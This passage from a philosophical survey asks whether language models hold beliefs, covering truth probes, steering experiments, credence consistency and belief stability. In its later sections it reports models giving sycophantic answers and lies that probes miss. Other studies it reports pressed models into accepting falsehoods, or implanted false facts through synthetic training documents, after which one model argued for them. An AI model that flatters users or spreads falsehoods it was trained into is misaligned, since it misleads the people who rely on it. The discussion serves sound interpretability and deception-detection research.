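A more moderate view is that a model's text has meaning but the model did not supply it. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, although the photocopier intends nothing. Lederman and Mahowald explore the idea that language models are similar, and that even their new sentences get their meaning from human writing. On this view, we learn from a chatbot as we learn from a library. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although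 the snow knows nothing. This is a good reason to doubt Cappelen and Dever's inference that a model has knowledge because it answers reliably.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that models preserve meaning as photocopiers do. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If English* texts had the same statistical properties as English texts, training on either would plausibly produce the same weights, so they conclude that the model is not sensitive to what makes text intelligible. But a photocopier would also make the same marks from an English book and an identical-looking English* book, and each copy would mean what its original meant. A copy can therefore inherit meaning even if the copier cannot distinguish the two languages.

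Lederman and Mahowald find a more serious difficulty in models' ability to coin names for new things. Suppose a coding agent discovers a fault in a company's software, calls it "Driftwood", and writes in its report that Driftwood also affects the payroll system. Nobody has used the name for this fault before, so its reference can't come from earlier text. One explanation is that the agent intended the name to refer to the fault. Interpretationists can accept this if attributing that intention explains the agent's behaviour well.

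A defender of the library view could say "Driftwood" refers to nothing until the company's engineers adopt the name. Yet the report seems to be right or wrong about the payroll system before anyone reads it. Or the name might get its reference from the intentions of whoever asked for the report. That is plausible if they asked the agent to name any faults it found, but less plausible if they had no idea it would.

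### Playing a character and playing a game

Fictionalists treat claims about a chatbot's beliefs like claims about a fictional character's beliefs. It is true in the stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, although he never existed. Similarly, Shanahan and two co-authors suggested in 2023 that we think of chatbot dialogue as role play. On this view, the model writes what a helpful assistant would say, just as it would write a pirate's lines if we asked it to play one.

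The role-play view fits Allan Brooks's conversation well. A character in a story about a great discovery would also deny being stuck in a role-play, so we can't find out whether a model is role-playing by asking it. But role play doesn't rule out belief. An actor improvising as a geographer needs real information about Burundi, and so does a model. The view also fits agents less well, because an agent playing an assistant sends real emails, unlike a character in a story. A merely fictional belief cannot cause a real email, so something in the system must cause it, whether we attribute that to the model or to the character.

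Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, suggests that the model is playing a game. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and its later answers were consistent with this: Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, his bride was also in Berdychiv, and an admirer who wanted to see where he was married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. He would attribute millions of other beliefs to it on the same grounds, so he is not a sceptic about belief.

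Frankish is sceptical about what models want. People talk to inform, warn or persuade one another because they are social creatures whose needs depend on cooperation. A language model has no needs, so Frankish sees no reason to attribute such desires to it. He compares it to a chess computer, whose moves we can predict by assuming only that it wants to play chess. In his view, the language model wants to play the "chat game", whose aim is to give suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear responses. Instructions can change the rules for a particular session, for example by asking for fiction. On this account, the researchers changed the rules for GPT-4o, and it made good moves in the new game without trying to convince anyone about chemtrails. Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because they have many beliefs but only one goal.

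Frankish argues that people are not just playing the chat game, because their talk is connected to a great deal of other behaviour, and we need to attribute more desires to them to make sense of it all. His conclusion about language models therefore depends on their producing nothing but text. If an agent searches through files, runs programs and tries another method when the first one fails, a desire to chat may no longer be enough to predict what it will do. The agent would still have no biological needs, but in Dennett's method needs are only a starting point for attributing desires, and later behaviour can change the interpretation.

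### What tools, images and bodies change

Shanahan's doubts also depend on the kind of system. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading that a chatbot is "just" a token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. He says his claims were about when the word "belief" is appropriate. We ordinarily use it to make sense of people and animals, who find things out and change what they do as a result. A friend can go and look whether a pot is full, and a dog can look in its bowl, but a simple chatbot can do neither. Shanahan thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as systems gain images, tools and bodies.

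In 2022, none of these additions yet satisfied him. A system that consulted Wikipedia and updated itself would be a better candidate for belief, but it would still not share a world with other speakers as people do. A model that accepted images as input might produce the sentence "This is a picture of a dog" because it had detected a kennel. SayCan, a robot, used a language model to suggest useful steps, such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill, and a separate component used the robot's sensors to judge whether each step was possible. The robot acted in the world, but its language model had learned only from text.

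We have to reassess these limits for each new system. Many current chatbots accept images, search the web and run code. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and withdraws its earlier diagnosis does something close to checking a claim against the world. Its weights usually stay the same, so it may lose what it has found out when the session ends unless it can save notes. But even an agent with a camera and a good memory could check a claim and then report whatever its user wanted to hear. To know whether a system has beliefs, we therefore need to know not only whether it can check its claims, but also whether the results affect its internal states and whether its answers depend on those states.

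## Is there an internal state that tracks truth and is used?

If a coding agent has beliefs, reading an error message should change some internal state that marks "the program works" as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out the conditions such a state must meet to count as a belief. They look inside the model partly because a standard way to elicit people's credences, paying them according to the accuracy of their forecasts, won't work on it. Payment gives people a reason to report what they really think, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

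They propose four criteria, and a state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state marks mostly true statements as true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers.
- Coherence: if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks the negation as false and gives the same verdict on a rewording. It also covers combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
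- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and plants.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to work out what to write.

### Why no single criterion is enough

Accuracy matters because beliefs are supposed to explain why models do so well, and false beliefs would rarely explain success. The criterion also follows Davidson, who thought an interpreter must start by assuming that a speaker is mostly right. But we can test accuracy only on statements whose truth we are sure of, which excludes "humans have free will" and most forecasts. Nearly all the true statements that remain are also easy to verify online and widely believed, so a state that tracked popular opinion would pass the test too.

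Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, since a model trained on lies could reasonably believe falsehoods. They decided against this because it is much harder to test whether beliefs are reasonable for a model trained on most of the internet.

We can test whether a model's internal state is coherent without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state won't mark it as both even and odd. Some coherence is also needed for the model to have an identifiable belief. If a state marked "seven is larger than two" as true and "two is smaller than seven" as false, we couldn't say which number the model believed was larger. But a state can easily be coherent without tracking truth. The facts of a merely possible world are coherent with each other, and a model could represent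 such a world in detail without believing that it was the actual one.

Uniformity lets us read a model's beliefs about questions we can't answer ourselves. On its own it is a very weak requirement, since a state that only registered whether a sentence contained "not" would work equally well for every subject. It is also the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement and accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity therefore seems to matter more for finding a model's beliefs than for whether it has any.

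*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives an example that shows why an internal state must be used to count as a belief. An investor's uncle is always wrong about the stock market, so she makes accurate forecasts by reversing his predictions. Her forecasts rest entirely on what he tells her, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own predictions. Similarly, a researcher could extract accurate verdicts from a model's activations even if those verdicts played no part in what the model did. Use isn't sufficient either, because the state for grammatical number guides a model's choice of verb forms, and few people would call that state a belief.

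In 2023, Harding proposed three criteria for deciding when a probe has found a representation of a linguistic property, such as being plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use them for its task, and they must be able to misrepresent the property. The information criterion corresponds to the accuracy criterion for belief, and the use criterion is much like the one for belief, although use is easier to test for grammar. If we change a state from plural to singular, we know which verb the model should now choose. We can't predict the effect of changing a belief so simply, because what a system does with a belief also depends on its goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from having more true beliefs, but would use them to write very different things.

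Coherence and uniformity have no equivalent in Harding's list. Herrmann and Levinstein leave out misrepresentation because a state that marks statements as true or false can obviously mark them wrongly. This holds only if we already know that the state represents truth. A state that marks a popular myth as true may represent truth and be wrong, or represent popular opinion and be correct. The same problem arises with the frog's state, which might represent flies alone or flies-or-bees, and none of the four criteria solves it alone.

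### How a probe reads a vector

A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding a state of this kind. It multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector of weights, θ, is a candidate truth direction. The probe's only input is the activation vector a statement produces. Suppose these vectors had only two numbers and θ = (2, −1). If a statement produced the vector (1.5, 1), the weighted sum would be 3 − 1 = 2 and the probe would output 0.88. For a statement with the vector (−0.5, 1), the sum would be −2 and the output 0.12.

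Researchers can find θ by training the probe on statements labelled true or false. A simpler method is to average the vectors of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ_true − μ_false.

If the averages were (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5), this would give (2, −1), the direction in the example.

The probe's score tests only accuracy, but we can also use the same direction to test whether the model uses what the probe detects, by steering. Subtracting θ from (1.5, 1) gives (−0.5, 2), which lowers the probe's output from 0.88 to 0.05. We then let the model continue from the altered vector and see whether it writes something different.

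Because the probe is trained to match the labels, it may combine information in the vector into a better forecast than any the model makes. The probe's output is therefore not necessarily the model's credence.

### The trouble with "not"

In an early study, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used OPT-6.7b, a small model from Meta. They collected about 6,000 statements on six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", then trained probes on five subjects at a time and tested them on the sixth. The probes, which were slightly more complex than linear ones, did well on the subject left out of training, so they seemed to have found a general representation of truth.

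Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model. On scientific facts, probes for three late layers were right 81% to 83% of the time. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. New probes trained on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies reached only 53% to 60%. The first probes were not simply ignoring the word "not", which would have given an accuracy of about 18%. They had detected something that usually matched the truth in short affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

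Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels and makes use of negation. It takes pairs consisting of a statement, x⁺, and its negation, x⁻, and trains a probe to minimise

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The left-hand term penalises the probe if its two outputs don't add up to 1. Coherence requires this because a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. A probe could meet this requirement by outputting 0.5 every time, so the right-hand term penalises the probe unless one of the outputs is close to 0.

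We can see the weakness of this method with two statements and their negations. One probe detects truth, and the other detects only the absence of "not":

| Statement | Is it true? | Truth probe | "No negation" probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | no | 0 | 0 |
| The earth is flat | no | 0 | 1 |
| The earth is not flat | yes | 1 | 0 |

For "Paris is in France", both probes have a loss of [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0. For "The earth is flat", the truth probe has a loss of [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0, and the other probe also has a loss of 0. So the method can't distinguish the two probes, although the truth probe is always right and the other is right half the time. Any feature that is present in exactly one member of each pair will also minimise the loss.

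To hide the difference in grammar from their probes, Burns and colleagues adjusted the vectors of affirmative and negated statements separately, so that both groups had the same average and spread. Their probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with plain statements and their negations, accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In one late layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, so it had learned to detect "not" despite the adjustment.

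A better adjustment might fix this, but other features would still behave coherently. For any property P, such as being widely believed, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, is always 1. Requiring probes to obey more of the laws of probability would exclude some of these alternatives, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it would not come close to isolating truth.

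A probe trained with this loss also can't measure the model's credences, because the loss is lower for outputs near 0 and 1, however confident the model is. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair give a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001.

### From one direction to several

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found directions in language models' activations that separated simple true statements from simple false ones. Friedman and Duede report that this linear structure was clear in sufficiently large models, and that Marks and Tegmark could make a model treat a true statement as false by intervening on its activations. However, the direction for statements such as "Paris is in France" could differ from the direction for their negations, which counts against uniformity and coherence.

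In 2024, Bürger and two colleagues offered an explanation, which is that models have at least two directions for truth. One, which we can call g, separates true from false statements whatever their form. The other, q, reverses when the statement contains a negation. In a simplified version, each statement adds the following to the activation vector:

- true affirmative: g + q
- false affirmative: −g − q
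- true negated: g − q
- false negated: −g + q

A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn the direction g + q. For a true negated statement, its sum will be (g + q)·(g − q) = |g|² − |q|². If q is longer than g, this is negative, so the probe will tend to classify true negations as false and do worse than chance. This could have happened to Levinstein and Herrmann's probes. If the training data includes both forms equally, q cancels out and the probe can learn g. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier built by Bürger and colleagues reached 94% accuracy using the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model.

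Vicidomini (2026) adds that the signal is concentrated in a single direction for facts the model knows, and spreads over more directions as the model's knowledge decreases. If this holds generally, a model's states are most belief-like where it is well informed. A probe trained on familiar facts would then probably be least reliable on obscure and disputed questions, where we most want to use it.

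### Recent tests

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) is the most direct test of the four criteria. Mendozza and Søgaard applied linear probes to the main activation vectors and to single attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. In large models, the probes were highly accurate, and steering along their directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, but coherence was only moderate. They found the results particularly encouraging for attention heads and concluded that models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play the basic causal role of a belief.

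Moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, since people also contradict themselves and miss obvious conclusions. The larger doubt is that different internal states may meet different criteria.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, give reasons for this doubt. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a 2024 Meta model, with five kinds of statement:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
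- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

Probes trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the other kinds. The ethical examples make it harder to treat this as strong evidence of uniformity, because their labels reflect whether the behaviour was right, and "I told the jury the correct information" could describe good behaviour that never happened. A probe trained on chemistry that also works on the ethical examples may be tracking something broader than truth, such as whether a statement is acceptable. Ying and colleagues also say that using an AI model to write most of the other statements could have introduced misleading patterns.

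The probes almost completely failed on two kinds of lying. In one test, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, that counted as a sycophantic lie. In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements violated the instruction and counted as lies. The probes scored about 0.55 on both tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the second test, a probe that tracked literal truth and ignored the instruction would have scored close to 0, because it would have rated the "lies" as true. The probes seem to have tracked neither literal truth nor obedience to the prompt.

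The sycophantic answers may not have been lies. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with us about a mathematical question, we have some reason to change our minds. In some of the cases where the model switched its answer, it may have changed its belief, and then a probe that detected no lie would have been correct.

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the data together, it did well on everything. So at least one direction separates honest from dishonest answers in all these cases, and the earlier probes had missed it. But as Ying and colleagues warn, a probe that needs examples of sycophancy to detect it may miss forms of lying that nobody thought to include.

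Post-training seems to make truth probes work less well on sycophancy. Probes trained on the other truth types (ethical statements excluded) scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Post-training had moved the model's sycophantic answers further from other falsehoods in activation space. A probe for ordinary factual truth would therefore probably not have shown whether ChatGPT was flattering Allan Brooks or had come to accept his mathematics.

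Models that write out long chains of thought raise a different difficulty, because the answer they are heading toward can change as they write. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports attempts to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from their activations during this reasoning. Linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed close to chance. Attention probes, which combine information from many tokens and weight the relevant ones more heavily, succeeded. A model may therefore have a settled answer even when a linear probe fails, because the answer may be recorded elsewhere in its reasoning. But the more a probe combines and reweights, the harder it is to be sure that it is reading a state of the model rather than working out the answer itself.

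### Does steering change a belief or a word?

Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true or false and compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" with and without steering the activations along a candidate truth direction. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a test of whether a model uses the direction to encode truth. If steering towards falsity makes the model's answers systematically worse, that is evidence that it does.

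A less interesting possibility is that the direction only raises the score of the word "True" when the model chooses its next token. Steering would then change whether the model labels a statement "True", but not how it uses that statement in other tasks.

Herrmann and Levinstein describe a better kind of test with an imaginary example. A person who wants to stay dry asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. We push the vector for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model now recommends the newspaper, which would give some protection. In another example, we do the same to "75 is bigger than 50", and the model advises someone who wants to save money to buy a $75 record player instead of a $50 one. Neither answer contains the words "true" or "false". To produce these answers, the altered state has to combine with the goal in the prompt, as a false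 belief would.

The steering experiment by Ying and colleagues provides partial evidence that a model uses an internal state that tracks truth. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of each correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions increased the difference in log-probability by 0.05 on average, multiplying the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 1.05. Steering along the general truth direction reduced the difference by 0.07, multiplying the odds by about 0.93. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and minimal when it favoured the wrong one.

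Steering along these directions affects more than the words "true" and "false", but the effect is small and rarely flips an answer. It also applies the same push to every question. Someone who stops believing that umbrellas keep people dry will change their advice about rainy days without becoming less reliable about where Balzac was married. The steering is therefore more like a change in how strongly the model favours accurate answers than a change in any particular belief.

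The negative result for the general direction also raises a problem for the four criteria. Ying and colleagues suggest that this direction may be a combination of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. If so, none of these directions is both uniform and used. Alternatively, they suggest that the general direction may have mixed in sycophancy, which a quiz about facts doesn't test. Mendozza and Søgaard's more positive finding shows that steering can reliably change behaviour. Showing that steering changes a belief would also require the behaviour to change in the way we would expect from a change in that particular belief.

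### Can internal evidence identify a belief by itself?

Friedman and Duede argue that probing can't establish that a model has an internal state that tracks truth, because what a probe finds depends on what researchers decide to look for. For example, probes of a model trained on Othello games gave very different results depending on whether researchers classified the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". Researchers who look for truth may likewise find something that only overlaps with it. Friedman and Duede also note that it would be strange for a person to have a representation of truth and not use it.

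They compare this with research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through disturbances in their own electric fields. When two fish meet, each changes its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Scientists mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They later watched fish catching prey and realised that such signals were mainly communication, while prey produced much narrower ones. When they switched to narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

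The argument is convincing against anyone who thinks that a high probe score is enough, because nothing about a pattern of numbers by itself makes it a belief rather than an assumption adopted for the sake of argument. But it isn't an objection to Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria as a whole, because one of them, use, already requires effects on behaviour. Steering is a behavioural experiment that we can't perform on people, in which researchers change a candidate belief directly and leave the conversation unchanged.

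Researchers can also combine the two approaches by reading the model's activations while running the test that Friedman and Duede propose for telling belief from acceptance. If the internal state changed in response to evidence but not when only the stakes changed, it would be much more like a belief than a convenient assumption. Friedman and Duede expect that designing suitable data for such tests will be a research project in itself.

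### What a truth direction leaves out

Even a perfect truth direction would meet only some of the requirements of the logical view. It assigns one value to a whole sentence, so it has no separate parts for Lois, Clark and flying. Another mechanism, such as the tags that bind Greg to Italy, could supply those parts, but the belief would then consist of several states working together rather than a position along one direction.

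The evidence for inference is partial. A probe that handles negation and conjunction correctly shows that the model represents how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers as sentences became logically more complex, as we would expect if the model evaluated the parts before the whole. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the best general direction was least accurate on logical statements, at 85%. A score on logical statements also doesn't show that the model would draw the conclusion when a task required it, which the umbrella test is meant to check.

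Models may need further directions to represent some logical differences. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) argues that models represent statements that happen to be false differently from statements that couldn't be true. The evidence is still thin, since one of the paper's best results comes from only 85 outputs, 12 of them labeled "coherent". Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* adapts an argument by the logician Alfred Tarski to show that no probe can fully capture truth, even in principle. This doesn't count against models having beliefs, since no person's beliefs fully capture truth either.

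A single direction also cannot represent one claim nested inside another. A high score for "Lois believes that Superman can fly" means that the model marks the whole sentence as true, but we cannot infer from the score how the model represents what Lois believes.

The remaining requirement is that the attitude be distinct from the content. A truth direction seems to allow this, because a model can represent the same proposition while moving it from "true" to "false". But believing is only one of several ways of treating something as true. Probes trained on facts about the real world also give high scores to statements about Frodo that are true in the story, and a person who correctly answers a quiz about *The Lord of the Rings* doesn't believe that anyone carried a ring to Mordor. Ying and colleagues found other directions that are specific to particular kinds of truth, so a model may well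 have the information it needs to distinguish Middle-earth from the real world. Whether it believes a statement would then depend on that information as well as on the truth direction.

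## Are the states stable enough, and who would the believer be?

Suppose a model tells a doctor that a patient probably has kidney disease, then advises against a cheap test that would be worth doing even if the disease were much less likely. We would hesitate to say that the model believes the patient is ill. Interpretationists count a system as a believer if attributing beliefs to it predicts what it does, so they should expect a believer's answers to fit together. Smolin and Wilder tested whether models' answers do. For each case, they looked for a single number, interpretable as a degree of belief, that would predict a model's answers to many different questions.

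### One number behind sixteen answers

They used three kinds of cases, with 500 of each. In the first, the model read the profile of a real American patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a Werewolf game, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and assessed one player. In the third, it read about a survey experiment and predicted which of two conditions would give the higher average result.

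The model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. It had to estimate a probability in three of them and make a decision in the other 13. One decision prompt was simply whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 expressed four probability thresholds in three ways each. For the threshold of one third, one prompt was an instruction to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least that high. In another, missing a case counted as twice as bad as an unnecessary test. The last was a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Anyone who maximises expected value should say yes to all three when the probability is above one third, and no when it is below.

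Let z be the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the patient has the disease. Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability the model states varies randomly around z. For each yes-or-no decision j, they assume that

log [P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))] = α_j + β_j × log [z / (1 − z)], with β_j > 0.

Each prompt has its own α_j and β_j, which are the same for every patient, while z varies between patients. Since β_j is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, any behaviour would pass the test, because a single number can encode any set of answers. Its first decimal place could record the first answer, its second the second answer, and so on.

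Suppose that for the prompt with a threshold of a third, α = 1.39 and β = 2. The equation then says that the odds of "yes" are 4 × [z / (1 − z)]²:

- If z = 0.2, the odds are 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so P(yes) is 20%.
- If z = 1/3, the odds are 4 × 0.5² = 1, so P(yes) is 50%.
- If z = 0.5, the odds are 4 × 1² = 4, so P(yes) is 80%.

This model applies the right threshold, but loosely. With β = 10 and the same threshold, P(yes) would be about 0.1% at z = 0.2 and 99.9% at z = 0.5.

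After estimating α and β from some cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred z in new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable of the nine models, their predictions correctly ordered 80% to 95% of the pairs of cases in which a model had answered differently (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), where guessing would get half. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variance in these models' answers (R²). They were much less accurate for less capable models. Giving each case a second hidden number made almost no difference. For the best models, the predictions remained accurate for a style of instruction and a subject that the researchers had left out when fitting the equation.

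Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the models believe anything. One reason for doubt is that all 16 prompts contained the same patient profile and asked the model to reason before answering. A model with no settled view would still give consistent answers if it worked out the risk afresh each time, as would a simple formula that calculated a risk score from age and blood pressure. The results are good evidence that capable models use the same information coherently for different purposes, which is part of what we expect of a believer. But we can't tell from them whether a model would keep its view in a conversation with someone who disagreed.

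### Measuring a credence

Researchers usually measure a model's credence by asking it for a number, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by reading the probabilities of its tokens. But a model might write "80%" because people often write "80%" in similar texts. If it always gives the answer it considers more likely, it could say "yes" ten times out of ten when asked repeatedly, even with a credence of only 0.6. Token probabilities mislead if the model is lying or playing a role.

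Smolin and Wilder help answer the objection to stated numbers. They compared predictions of a model's decisions based only on the probability it stated with predictions based on all its other answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance, so it was closely related to what the models decided. For weak models, it predicted decisions much less well.

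A stated probability can also be informative even if the number is inaccurate. Suppose a model puts an event at 60% and then refuses a bet on it at two to one. The apparent contradiction may only mean that the model is more reluctant to say yes when the question mentions a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule, although they still said yes more often as z rose. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief that they do not hold directly as probabilities. The same is probably true of many people.

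The method cannot detect consistent pretence. If a model playing an alarmist doctor stated high probabilities and recommended screening to match, the researchers would find a coherent z that belonged to the character.

### True statements among invented ones

Other evidence suggests that models' judgments about simple facts are easy to change. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after showing the models 100 statements about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

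For cities, 36.3% of the true statements went from accepted to not accepted. The models had initially accepted only about 61% of the true statements, so they stopped accepting more than half of those. Statements about places in well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, had a smaller effect, at 26.1%. These changes seem to count against the claim that the models believed Surat was in India, but the baseline prompt had no extra text, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the invented places and how much from putting any list of 100 statements before the question.

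Dies and colleagues also looked for instability in the models' activations. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then trained it again with the invented statements labelled as true. After retraining, the probe stopped classifying 32.7% of the true statements about word definitions as true, compared with 4.5% for medical statements and 2.1% for statements about cities.

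Only the probe changed between the two tests, while the model and its activations stayed the same, so these percentages don't measure a change of mind. They suggest that true and invented definitions produce similar activation vectors, so that how a probe classifies one kind depends on how researchers label the other. Cities were the most stable subject for the probes but the least stable in the models' answers, which is another reason to think the two results measure different things.

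### Friendship and scepticism

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models have core beliefs, which people protect even when they can't answer an objection, because so many of their other beliefs depend on them. They pressed models to accept five falsehoods: that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that the Earth is flat and that 2 + 2 = 5. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, with a different strategy at each turn. In some turns they appealed to friendship and trust. In others they argued that a model has no real knowledge, only training data, and then used whatever the model had conceded against it.

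All eight models from October 2025 eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. In one conversation, the user asked DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 to take a risk "just between us", and it agreed that the Earth was flat. GPT-4o went further and described a sun "circling like a lamp across the ceiling of a vast room". The eight successor models from February 2026 were harder to persuade. Some resisted appeals to friendship even when the user threatened to end the conversation. The newer models also eventually gave way, mostly after conceding abstract points about their own lack of knowledge.

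The study shows that this can happen, but not how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a given turn if it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement in any of the five. They tested no people. They excluded answers that a model explicitly presented as hypothetical, but they acknowledge that some of the rest may have been unannounced pretence, and GPT-4o's description of a lamp-lit ceiling does read like the opening of a story.

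A belief also doesn't have to be a core belief. Most of us would give up our belief about where a friend lives as soon as someone told us she had moved. For ordinary belief, the reason for the change matters. Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* allow a model to change its answer when given new evidence, but an appeal to friendship is not evidence about the shape of the Earth. A model that gives way to such an appeal therefore fails the stability condition, at least in that conversation, unless it is only pretending.

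The sceptical arguments are harder to assess. A philosophy student may concede that she can't prove she isn't dreaming, and even say that she suspends judgement. If she then leaves early to catch her bus, we conclude that she never stopped believing in the bus. A chatbot that only produces text doesn't act in ways that would let us check its beliefs like this, so we have little except its words to go on.

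### A new belief or a new role

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models' beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals and depend far more on context.

In one experiment, they told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The result was different when the prompt asked Gemini to pretend to be Qwen. They also gave Gemini the role of a secret agent guarding a facility under the White House. Gemini wrote stage directions for itself, and in scenarios like this, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity.

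Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, the change was not unreasonable, because a system prompt is one of a model's few sources of information about where it is running. A model that gives opposite answers in two conversations may therefore have received different evidence, adopted a role or changed its answer under pressure. Only the last is the kind of instability that counts against belief. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents, because a system that edits files or runs programs can act in ways that contradict its statements.

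### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by trying to give a model a particular belief and then checking whether the result behaves like a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 falsehoods, including the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used three methods on Llama 3.3 70B: stating the falsehood in a persuasive system prompt, editing the parts of the network associated with the fact, and training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the falsehood as true.

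They first tested whether the model applied the falsehood when the task didn't mention it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, for example, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out. The model usually applied the falsehood if it came from a prompt or the synthetic documents, unless the claim was wildly implausible. Direct editing worked poorly. Like Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella test, these tasks are good evidence that the model uses what it has learned.

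Slocum and colleagues challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the falsehood for four turns. The model often abandoned the falsehood when it came from the prompt, but usually kept it when it came from the documents, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it. In a separate test, they trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, in the same way and found that letting it think for longer made almost no difference.

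Some of the implanted facts produced mixed results. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel would presumably call this an in-between case of belief.

A standard truth probe classified most of the falsehoods as true, whether they came from the prompt or the documents, so it failed to distinguish the falsehoods the model would defend from those it would drop. Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and looked for any direction that would separate the two, including on a subject left out of the probe's training. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all those about events after the model's original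 training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the falsehoods, because the synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages and the probe may have detected a trace of that.

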